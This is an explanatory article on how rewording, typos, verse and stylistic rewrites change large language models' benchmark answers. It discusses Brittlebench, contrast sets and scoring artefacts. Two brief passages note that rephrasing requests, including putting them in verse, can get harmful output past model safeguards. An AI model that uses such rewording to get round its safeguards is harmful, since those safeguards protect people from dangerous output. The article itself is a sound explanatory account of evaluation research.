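# How riddles, poems and unusual wording affect the answers of large language models

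## What it means for wording to change an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text, and it writes the replies in a chatbot. It can answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the question is reworded with the same meaning. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines it as how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of its input.

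A user who happens to choose an unlucky wording gets a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong. Wording also worries people who test models, because they usually ask each question in one tidy form. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes IBM software that automatically rewords test questions, argues that scores from clean questions overstate how well models handle the typing and phrasing of real users.

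The question "Pens cost £2 for three. What do twelve cost?" illustrates most of the ideas involved. Twelve pens make four lots of three, and each lot costs £2, so the answer is £8.

### From prompt to answer

The prompt is the text that the model receives, including the question. Software splits it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. From the sequence of tokens, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This choice often involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed that chance to see the effect of wording alone.

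This procedure does not guarantee that a model will treat two wordings with the same meaning alike. Tran points out that a model operates on tokens, not on characters or meaning. A typing error can split a familiar word into rare fragments. A person reads "twelv" as "twelve", but the model receives a different token sequence than the correct spelling would have produced.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build these models. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous amount of text and becomes a base model, which can predict text but has not been trained to answer users. Given the pens question, a base model might well continue with another exercise, as if the question came from a worksheet. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further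 on chosen examples and rewarding the outputs they want.

Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a rhymed riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then explained, line by line, how a white cube could count as dark. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the riddle, and chose the coffee bean. This is a single adapted example, so it doesn't show how often reasoning helps.

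### What an accuracy figure contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right, so 800 correct answers out of 1,000 is 80%. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy measured with one fixed wording mixes the difficulty of the questions for the model with the model's sensitivity to how the tester happened to phrase them.

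Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. If rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy is unchanged even though twenty answers are different. Tran saw this when swapping in easily confused words, which left each model's accuracy almost unchanged but flipped about fifty of its answers.

Models also sometimes reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) documents this on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Lucky answers are less likely on open questions, such as the one about pens.

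### Two tests that expose opposite faults

A meaning-preserving rewording changes how a question is phrased but not its content or its correct answer. Romanou and colleagues use a practical version of this definition, which requires the expected answer to stay the same and the rewording to keep all the information the answer depends on. Tone and style can change, so a question rewritten as verse can qualify.

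A same-answer test rewords a question in this way and checks whether the model still gives the correct answer. A changed-answer test alters a few words so that the correct answer changes, and checks whether the model gives the new answer. The pens question can be used for both tests.

| Version | Wording | Correct answer | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A shop sells pens in threes, at £2 a set. How much would a dozen come to? | £8 | Same-answer |
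| Typos | Pens csot £2 for three. Waht do twelv cost? | £8 | Same-answer |
| Verse | Two pounds is the price of three pens on the shelf. / So what would I pay to get twelve for myself? | £8 | Same-answer |
| Riddle-like description | I carry ink in a thin tube, and people write with me. Two pounds buys three of me. What do twelve of me cost? | £8 | Same-answer |
| Irrelevant sentence | Pens cost £2 for three. The shop closes at five. What do twelve cost? | £8 | Same-answer |
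| One number altered | Pens cost £2 for four. What do twelve cost? | £6 | Changed-answer |

Both tests are needed because a program can pass one without working out the answer. A program that prints "£8" in reply to anything about pens passes every same-answer test in the table and fails only when the number changes. A program that gives a new answer after every edit has the opposite fault. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) called the first fault being overly stable and the second being overly sensitive. An overly stable system misses changes in meaning, as when a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 becomes one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881, while an overly sensitive system treats inputs with the same meaning as different.

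The terms vary from paper to paper. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) uses "invariance" for stability under harmless edits and "equivariance" for the proper response to edits that matter. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) pairs invariance tests with "directional expectation" tests, in which the answer should change in a known way. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) call the changed-answer test a "contrast set" in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They had experts edit test questions by hand, and they counted a model as consistent only if it was right on every version in a set. They cautioned that failing a contrast set reveals a fault, but passing one cannot rule faults out, since nobody can write down every possible variation.

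Passing either kind of test does not show that a model's answers are right. A same-answer test needs no answer key, because the tester only compares the model's replies with each other, and *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) presents this as the method's appeal. But a model that answers £24 to every version of the pens question passes despite being wrong every time. Changed-answer tests can have a similar gap. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applied both kinds of edit to the same school maths problems in eleven languages and, after altering a number, counted how often the model still gave the old answer. A low count is a good sign, but the new answers may still be wrong.

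The scheme works only if rewording preserves the meaning, and a rewording can change the meaning by accident. A typo that turns £2 into £3 makes £12 the correct answer. A stray sentence can make the question ambiguous. After "Pencils cost £3 for two", "What do twelve cost?" could also mean twelve pencils, at £18, so the question would need to name the pens. To guard against such changes, Faghih and colleagues had one model judge whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and had another check that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. Human annotators then looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92–98% of cases that the two questions asked the same thing, which is a good rate but leaves a few doubtful pairs in any large test.

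Irrelevant sentences fit the two faults less neatly than the table suggests. Adding one does not change the correct answer, so this is a same-answer test, and a model that uses the closing time in its sum has reacted to something that does not matter. But Jia and Liang blamed overstability for the errors in their own experiments with added sentences. The systems they tested could not tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. That diagnosis seems right when a model answers £18 to a question that names pens, because it has treated the price of pencils as the price of pens.

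Reworded test questions are much older than chatbots. For a trial of question-answering systems in 2000, assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote 193 variants of 54 questions, according to NIST's *QA Questions*. NIST found that changing "How tall is X?" to "X is how tall?" hurt some systems' performance but not others'. Some rewordings also changed the meaning of the question. NIST listed "What is Colin Powell best known for?" and "Who is Colin Powell?" among the pairs that had turned out not to be equivalent.

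### Misreading, bad reasoning and compliance

People say a model was "confused by the wording" when several different things have happened. In a misreading, the model's working starts from a different problem from the one in the prompt. For example, if the prompt asks for the price of 12 pens sold at three for £2, the model might take £2 to be the price of one pen and answer £24. In a failure of reasoning, the working starts from the right problem but goes wrong later. The model might correctly find that it needs four lots at £2 each, then add four and two instead of multiplying them, and answer £6.

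Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, give some idea of how common each kind of error is. They took 583 maths problems that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, had answered wrongly, and sorted the errors by hand. They found 185 errors in understanding the problem, 230 in logic and 135 in arithmetic or algebra, along with some smaller groups. An answer could count in more than one group. Of the errors in understanding, 69 concerned figures, tables and graphs. In the other 116, the model had ignored, invented or misinterpreted a condition. Misreading therefore accounted for a large part of the errors even though the problems were worded ordinarily. The study did not measure how many more errors unusual wording would cause.

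The line between the two kinds of error is partly a matter of convention. Yoshida and colleagues classed 12 errors as logic errors, although these also involved the conditions in the problem statement. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) classifies errors in a similar way. In its examples, a model that computes an area when the question asks for a perimeter has misunderstood the question, while a model that uses the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference has understood the question but misused a formula. Both models give an area instead of a length, so the two errors can be told apart only from the written working. Similarly, the answer of £24 in the pens example could come from misreading the price or from forgetting to divide by three. A fall in accuracy after rewording is therefore evidence that something went wrong, but it does not show at which stage.

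Wording can also change whether a model complies with a request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output past a model's safeguards by rephrasing their requests. That is a separate subject, which involves safeguards and attackers. A model has no reason to refuse a question about the price of pens, so a wrong answer means that it misunderstood the question or made a mistake in working out the answer.

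### Adversarial and natural wording

Wording is adversarial when someone has searched for it because it causes errors. In their main method, Jia and Liang prepared up to five distracting sentences for each paragraph, ran the system on every one, and kept the sentence that produced the worst answer. They also tried adding one of the sentences at random. One system they tested scored 80.0 on the original paragraphs, 46.9 with a random distractor and 34.2 with the worst one, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with the right answer.

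Human readers took the same test and scored 92.6 on the originals, 89.2 with a random distractor and 79.5 with the worst of the set. Jia and Liang attributed much of that last drop to ordinary carelessness. If five groups answer a question, one will probably slip, and a method that keeps only the worst result will pick out that slip. Scores found by searching for the most damaging wording therefore describe a worst case and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will meet an error. For a related reason, Gardner and colleagues wrote their contrast sets without using models, to avoid test questions shaped by the quirks of one particular system.

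Natural wording is what people produce without any such aim, including typos and roundabout phrasing. Tran's software marks an edit as in scope if a real user could have made it and it preserves the meaning, and excludes tricks such as instructions in invisible characters. This criterion is applied generously, since it also admits the look-alike letters that forgers use in fake web addresses. "Natural" is often an approximation in another sense too. Faghih and colleagues wanted paraphrases that reflect ordinary variation in language, but they had a model, GPT-4.1-mini, write them.

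Wording can be unusual without being adversarial. Few people ask for the price of pens in rhyme, but the couplet in the table is not adversarial, because nobody chose it for its results. It would be adversarial if someone had written twenty couplets, tried them all on a model and published this one because the model failed on it.

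## Paraphrases and misspellings, and how the effect is measured

Typos and paraphrases are the most common ways people's wording differs, so the drop in accuracy they cause gives a baseline for judging the effect of stranger wording such as verse. The broadest measurement is Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues built at Meta. They automatically altered the prompts in existing benchmarks in fifteen ways and compared each model's accuracy on the original and altered versions.

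### How Brittlebench works

The fifteen changes form four families.

| Family | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level noise | Typos; missing small words such as "of"; merged words; split words; spaces around punctuation; runs of spaces at random points |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Added context | A persona for the model; an emotional phrase; an explanatory paraphrase |
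| Paraphrase | Different vocabulary; different sentence structure; free rewording |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the paraphrases. Ordinary software added the noise. By default, it gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, a higher rate than in most people's typing.

The main tests used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), MathQA (maths word problems), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the Llama and Qwen families. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores may understate what it can do.

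GPT-5 examined 2,400 examples of the four riskiest changes (typos, missing words, merged words and split words) to check that the noisy questions kept their answers. It found five that had lost something essential, for instance because the noise had broken up a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with the model 94% of the time. About 98% of human ratings of the paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5. These checks show that a careful reader could still answer the questions, but they do not measure how many extra mistakes people would make.

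### What the changes cost

The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the eight models. For each change, Romanou and colleagues averaged a model's accuracy over the six benchmarks, then reported the most damaging change in each family.

| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
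| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level noise hurt every model. Paraphrasing barely affected most of them, and Llama 3.1-8B did slightly better on all three kinds of paraphrase than on the originals. The headline figure of about 21% comes from putting quotation marks around the prompt for that same model, which lowered its score from 43.48% to 21.87%, about the same as guessing.

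Each figure is a worst case, so it can overstate the typical loss. Claude's 6.49-point loss came from random runs of spaces, while its loss from typos was 4.28 points. The noise family also contains six changes and the paraphrase family only three, so noise has more chances to produce a bad result. On average across all the changes in a family, Claude loses about 3.2 points from noise and 0.1 from paraphrase, so the difference remains. For GPT-5 the difference nearly disappears, with average losses of 5.5 points from noise and 5.0 from paraphrase.

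GPT-5's result on paraphrases is also hard to interpret because ten of the fifteen changes lowered its score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, including one that only put spaces around punctuation. The drop on paraphrases may therefore have little to do with paraphrasing itself. It also varied greatly between benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for the average drop was 0.69 to 12.35 points.

A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting those where only two neighbouring models swapped places. Romanou and colleagues also measured agreement between the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0.94 when two neighbours among six models swap. Typos gave an average of 0.82 and line breaks 0.63, so some changes did more than swap two neighbours.

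Changes can also compound. When Romanou and colleagues applied two at a time to Qwen3-8B on MMLU, some pairs cut accuracy by up to about 45%.

Two further benchmarks asked for written answers, and the models failed differently on them. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level noise cut Llama 3.3-70B's score from 47.56% to 1.83%. The model copied the noise into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code would not run. It may still have understood the task. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same model lost only 3.22 points to word-level noise, while Qwen3-32B lost 14.88.

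### Separating hard questions from unlucky wording

Brittlebench separates the difficulty of the questions from the effect of their wording by splitting the variance of the model's results.

Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the mean score, *m*, is the share of all answers that are right. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Right answers lie 1 − *m* above the mean and wrong ones lie *m* below it, so the total variance is *m*(1 − *m*)² + (1 − *m*)*m*², which simplifies to *m*(1 − *m*).

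Now let *y* be the score of one answer, and *q* the model's accuracy on that question across all its wordings. The distance of *y* from the overall mean has two parts:

*y* − *m* = (*y* − *q*) + (*q* − *m*)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(*y* − *q*)(*q* − *m*). For any one question, the values of *y* − *q* add up to zero across the wordings, so the cross term vanishes from the average. That leaves:

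total variance = variance of *q* between questions + average of *q*(1 − *q*)

The item part is the variance between questions, which reflects that some questions are harder than others. The prompt part is the average of *q*(1 − *q*) over the questions. For a single question, *q*(1 − *q*) is zero if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and largest if the model gets it right in half the wordings. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total.

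Here is a small example with four questions in four wordings.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase | Typos | Padding | *q* | *q*(1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the sixteen answers are right, so *m* is 0.5625 and the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246. The prompt part is the average of the last column, 0.109, and the item part is the remaining 0.137. The brittleness score is 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%. Someone who tested only the original wording would report an accuracy of 75% and would not see how much the answers change with the wording.

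The prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. It accounted for over half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences in difficulty dominated on the other four benchmarks.

The brittleness score is a share of the total variation, so it can be high even when few answers change. Suppose a model gets three questions right in every wording and a fourth right in three wordings out of four. Only one of its sixteen answers is wrong, yet its score is 80%, because there is hardly any other variation. The score also depends on which changes are made to the wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that harsher changes would raise it, so it can be used to compare models on the same test but is not a fixed property of a model.

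### Typos in other experiments

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, made lighter changes to the text. In their main test they altered one letter in 10% of the words, either replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with replaced letters and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding fillers such as "um" and "you know" left it at 84.0%. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, either kind of typo lowered the same model's score by only about seven points.

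The maths results overstate the effect of misspelling, because a typo in a number can change the correct answer. Of the problems that four small models had solved without typos, they got 77% wrong when a typo was in a number and 33% wrong when it was not. The second figure is still large, so typos in numbers account for only part of the effect.

Other work also finds that typos do more harm on maths than on simpler tasks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that a 10% typo rate barely affected how well Qwen models judged whether one sentence follows from another. On maths problems in several languages, their accuracy fell from about 40% to about 27%, but only at a typo rate of 70%. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a typo in every second, third or fourth word lowered the accuracy of all three tested models on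 legal questions, by different amounts.

It is unclear whether reasoning helps a model cope with typos. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from 2026, on four benchmarks with and without its reasoning mode. Typos from hitting the wrong key lowered its score by an average of 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 with it. The largest drop, from 86% to 63%, came with reasoning on a test of choosing how a passage continues. Typos in numbers are unlikely to explain that drop. But in Brittlebench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost slightly fewer points to word-level noise when it wrote out its reasoning (2.38 rather than 2.79). The Claude result deserves more weight because that comparison used more than 80,000 questions, while the GPT-5.4 test used only 100 per benchmark.

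### Paraphrases in other experiments

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and five paraphrases of each, written by GPT-4o mini. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved.

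These counts are a poor guide to how far scores fell. Lunardi and colleagues put a model in the "worse" group if its original score was above the range of scores it got with random mixtures of paraphrases. That range is narrow over thousands of questions, so a small drop is enough to put a model in this group.

Other studies report the size of the effect directly, and their results differ. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), the strongest model, Gemma3-12B, scored 56.67% on the original MMLU questions and 55.51% or 54.34% on paraphrases, depending on the paraphrasing method. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports drops of 6 to 10 points on ARC for two models with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Together with Brittlebench, these results suggest that plain paraphrasing usually lowers a capable model's score by at most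 a few points, with larger drops in some small models.

Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed rankings little, which seems to contradict Brittlebench. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls with every pair of models that swaps places. All their values were above 0.9. But 34 models make 561 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 allows about 28 of them to swap. By Brittlebench's standard, in which any swap counts, many of these rankings would have changed too. Their models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a change of a few points cannot reorder models that far apart. Paraphrasing can therefore reorder models with similar accuracy, but it rarely makes a weak model score like a strong one.

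Lunardi and colleagues also found that, among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, those that answered more consistently were more accurate. Among smaller models, the more consistent ones were less accurate. Several of the weakest models had identical or nearly identical scores on all six benchmarks, at about the level of guessing, most likely because they chose the same option number every time.

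The largest set of variants is in Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, which included coding, writing and maths tasks. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast marked the answers out of 100. Instructions with higher average marks had less spread between variants, and a straight line through the data accounted for 70% of the variation. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but much of the pattern may come from the marking scale, because an average of 95 out of 100 is possible only if nearly all the marks are close to the top. Some variants also went beyond rewording by introducing vagueness or long irrelevant passages.

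### Could chance explain the differences?

Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from variation between runs of the same prompt. If a model would get a question right half the time in any wording, four wordings might well produce two right answers and two wrong ones, and the formula would count all of that variation as an effect of wording. They therefore describe their figure as an upper limit. Repeated runs would allow the prompt part to be split into these two sources of variation.

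Results can vary a lot between runs of the same prompt. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this on a programming benchmark and attributed 5% to 41% of the variance to chance, depending on the model, and the rest to differences between tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) puts the share due to chance at 10% to 34% for creative writing. Chance should affect Brittlebench's results for Claude less, because Romanou and colleagues set Claude to pick its most probable token each time.

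Chance is a much weaker explanation for the falls in average accuracy than for the brittleness score. It turns wrong answers right as well as right answers wrong, so these changes should largely cancel out over thousands of questions. Chance could inflate a worst-case figure a little, but it could not produce a loss of six to nine points.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, used a design that deals with the problem. They studied models used to judge texts written by other models or by people. Each of 25 judges assessed every item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", each followed by a request for YES or NO. The effect of wording is the agreement between the two instructions minus the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts.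 Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the reduction passed the threshold the researchers had set for practical importance. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary from 1 to 5.

Subtraction can make a judge that constantly contradicts itself look insensitive to wording, because such a judge has little agreement left to lose. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew conclusions only from judges that agreed with themselves at least 90% of the time. They had also withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because one of its instructions reversed the meaning of the answers and so created false disagreement.

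### Are model-written paraphrases too easy?

Brittlebench may underestimate the effect of paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewording may have made the questions more standard, or that models may do better on text written by models. Either would help to explain why Llama 3.1-8B improved. A person might paraphrase with slang, an unusual word order or a half-finished sentence, which a model told to keep the meaning is unlikely to use.

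It is not yet clear whether models find model-written paraphrases easier than those written by people. Lunardi and colleagues also used model-written paraphrases and still found that most models did worse, so such paraphrases are not always easier. Romanou and colleagues cite Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2024), who found consistent losses with rewordings written by people, but those were rewordings of task instructions, not questions. A fair test would give the same models the same questions in paraphrases by people and by a model. Until that is done, the small losses in Brittlebench are best taken as the effect of tidy paraphrases only.

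### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. The reports puzzled them because developers already train assistants on many phrasings of each task. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and marked the answers in two ways.

The traditional, strict method marked multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to the options, without letting it write a reply. This can fail when the template changes. One template told the model to reply "I have chosen option", followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will begin with "I", so the probability of an immediate "A" or "B" is a poor guide to what it would have chosen. For one benchmark with written answers, strict marking counted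 matching words, so "Fifty years" got only half marks when the correct answer was listed as "50 years". The alternative method gave the full reply and the correct answer to another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked it whether they matched.

Under strict marking, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC's harder questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model did the marking, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average correlation between rankings of four open-weight models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of competition maths problems, where the traditional software recognises equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results. The instability therefore comes from crude marking, which good software can avoid as well as a model can.

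This shows that some of the most alarming figures in earlier work resulted from how the answers were marked. It does not show that models are insensitive to wording, because the experiment did not test paraphrased or misspelt questions. Its templates changed the instructions and the option labels but not the questions.

Average scores can also stay stable while the answers to individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people mark a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each answered under all twelve templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template. The figure was 88% for short factual questions and 52% for GPQA. They present this as high agreement, but about a quarter of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others, and strict marking does not explain the difference. Some of these changes may reflect guessing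 on hard questions. On the maths problems, the templates also came with different worked examples.

Another objection to Hua and colleagues is that a model used as a marker is also sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent instructions on only eight questions out of ten, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Bellibatlu and colleagues present their results partly as an answer to Hua and colleagues. The objection is weaker than it looks, because those judges had to decide which response was better, while the marker in Hua and colleagues' study only had to compare a response with a known answer. On that task, it agreed closely with the human markers.

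The format of a question can lead a model to give a wrong answer after correct working, even without strict marking. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* reports results on 300 GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 solved 79.60% when it could write its own answer. When the problems became multiple-choice and the correct option was always "Something else", its working was right 80.00% of the time, but it chose the correct option only 16.67% of the time. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored 97.67% in the same format.

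Brittlebench avoids the crudest marking by letting the model write out a reply and then looking for the chosen letter between two markers. But it counts a reply without the markers as wrong, which probably inflated some of the largest losses. When the prompt also contained worked examples, quotation marks cut Llama 3.1-8B's score from 33.13% to 10.67%. Guessing would score much higher than that, so the model probably failed to give its answer in the required form.

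Failure to extract answers does not explain all of the drop in accuracy from word-level noise. Romanou and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning, leaving out every question for which the software could not extract an answer. Without written reasoning, Claude's accuracy still fell from 92.00% to 89.21% when typos, missing words and extra spaces were added.

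## Poems, old-fashioned language and story form

Style is the form of a question, not its content, so a question should have the same answer whether it is written in plain prose, verse, dialect or story form. Ordinary paraphrase usually lowers a capable model's score by a few points at most, but more unusual styles change several things at once.

### What verse brings with it

The couplet about pens rhymes, has a line break, and is longer than the plain question because it adds "on the shelf" and "for myself" only to rhyme. If a model got it wrong, any of these features could be the cause. A tester would have to change them one at a time to find out which.

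| Feature | The pens question with that feature changed |
|---|---|
| Line break | Pens cost £2 for three. / What do twelve cost? |
| Rare or old words | Pens cost £2 for three. Prithee, what do twelve cost? |
| Word order | Three for £2 do pens cost. Twelve cost what? |
| Metaphor | Slim wells of ink cost £2 for three. What do twelve cost? |
| Length | Pens cost £2 for three, as anyone who shops here knows. What do twelve cost? |

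Rhyme is hard to isolate, because finding a rhyme usually means adding or replacing words.

Metaphor can change or hide the content of a question. "Slim wells of ink" doesn't affect the answer here, since the sum is the same whatever the shop sells. But if the poem gave the price as "two golden moons", no reader could tell that the answer was £8. A poem is a fair same-answer test only if people can recover the original question from it. A careful tester would show each poem to readers who had not seen the plain version, and drop any poem they could not decode.

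Nobody seems to have published a controlled test that puts harmless questions into verse, has readers check them, and compares the results with those for the plain originals, so we don't know how much verse itself lowers accuracy. In November 2025, researchers reported that many models refused fewer requests when the requests were written in verse. This does not show that the models misunderstood the requests, because a model generally has to understand a request to carry it out.

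### Film reviews in biblical and poetic style

The closest thing to a test of verse asks models to judge sentences rather than answer questions. *DecodingTrust* (2023) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whether each of 872 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Software also rewrote the sentences in other styles. One method replaced single words with Shakespearean ones, such as "do" with "doth". Another rewrote whole sentences in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or Romantic poetry, at a milder and a stronger setting.

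*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on newer models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the milder setting for the whole-sentence styles.

| Style | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and extra spaces | 87.39 | 93.81 | 94.50 |
| Shakespearean word swaps | 83.26 | 92.66 | 92.32 |
| Tweet | 82.00 | 90.37 | 93.12 |
| Shakespearean sentences | 80.05 | 89.11 | 91.86 |
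| Biblical sentences | 70.99 | 84.52 | 87.84 |
| Romantic poetry | 68.58 | 86.01 | 86.93 |

GPT-4 scored 94.38% on the original sentences. Swapping in old words lowered its score by less than two points, while the poetic style lowered it by more than eight. At first sight, poetry is much harder to read than old vocabulary.

The rewriting itself probably explains much of that difference. The published examples of the poetic style are single sentences without rhyme, so they are hardly poems, and some have lost the meaning a model needs to label them reliably. An earlier paper on the same test suite, *aiXamine* (2025), prints several versions of one review. The Shakespearean version calls the film "a most refreshingly serious look at young women", but the poetic version breaks off at "the film's young ladies' view", before any verdict. In a biblical-style example from *DecodingTrust*, "the quench"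 replaces the humour that failed to engage a viewer.

Faulty test sentences are also a likely reason why models of very different strength score about the same on poetic sentences. The newer GPT-5 did less than one point better than GPT-4 on these sentences, although it gained about three points on the biblical ones. Deniz and colleagues report that GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Grok 4 also scored between 84% and 89% on the milder poetic style.

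Unfamiliar wording seems to matter too, at least for an older model. On the stronger poetic setting, GPT-3.5 scored 69.27% with no examples in its prompt, 72.28% with eight labelled examples in plain English, and 78.94% with eight in poetic style. GPT-4 gained less, rising from 85.78% with no examples to 87.96% with the plain ones and 89.18% with the poetic ones. The poetic examples may have accustomed the models to the style, or just to patterns produced by the rewriting software.

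### Old words and poetic meaning

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gives a little evidence on whether old language or verse is stranger to a model. The researchers took a small GPT-2 model trained only on simple children's stories and measured how far other texts pushed its internal activity away from its usual patterns. The average score was 527.9 for the training stories, 558.0 for poems in more modern English and 600.4 for Shakespeare, which puts Shakespeare more than twice as far from the stories as the other poems. Since much of Shakespeare is also verse, the extra distance probably comes from the old language. But the score measures unfamiliarity, not mistakes, and a large current model has been trained on a great deal of verse and old language.

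Understanding a whole poem is harder for a model than finding a plain question inside one. *Do Large Language Models Perform Well on Comprehending Poetic Logic* (2026) tested models on modern Chinese poems, with tasks such as restoring missing images and putting lines back in order. Without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 72.93% of the missing images right, but only 59.95% on a stricter score for whole poems. Gemini 3 Pro had the best whole-poem score on a task that depends on links between sentences, at 30.77%.

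Some of that gap is arithmetic, because a model that independently fills each of two blanks correctly 73% of the time will fill both correctly only 53% of the time. A poem may also allow more than one good image or order, unlike a question about the price of pens. These scores suggest that models have trouble following the sense of a poem from line to line. They concern literary interpretation, as does *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which includes an analysis of Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten as chatbot text.

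Famous verse creates a different problem, because a model may have memorized it. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) gave models the first half of couplets by the classical Persian poets Hafez and Saadi and asked for the second half. GPT-5.2 completed 44.5% of the Hafez couplets but only 2.6% of the Saadi couplets. Form cannot explain the difference, because both sets of poems have the same form. The models have probably seen some poems far more often than others. Giving GPT-5.2 a prose explanation of the missing half raised its Hafez score to 51.6%. When the researchers reworded that explanation, the score fell back to 44.5%, so the gain seems to have come more from words the explanation shared with the verse than from its meaning. A test of whether models can read questions in verse would therefore need newly written poems.

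### Dialect

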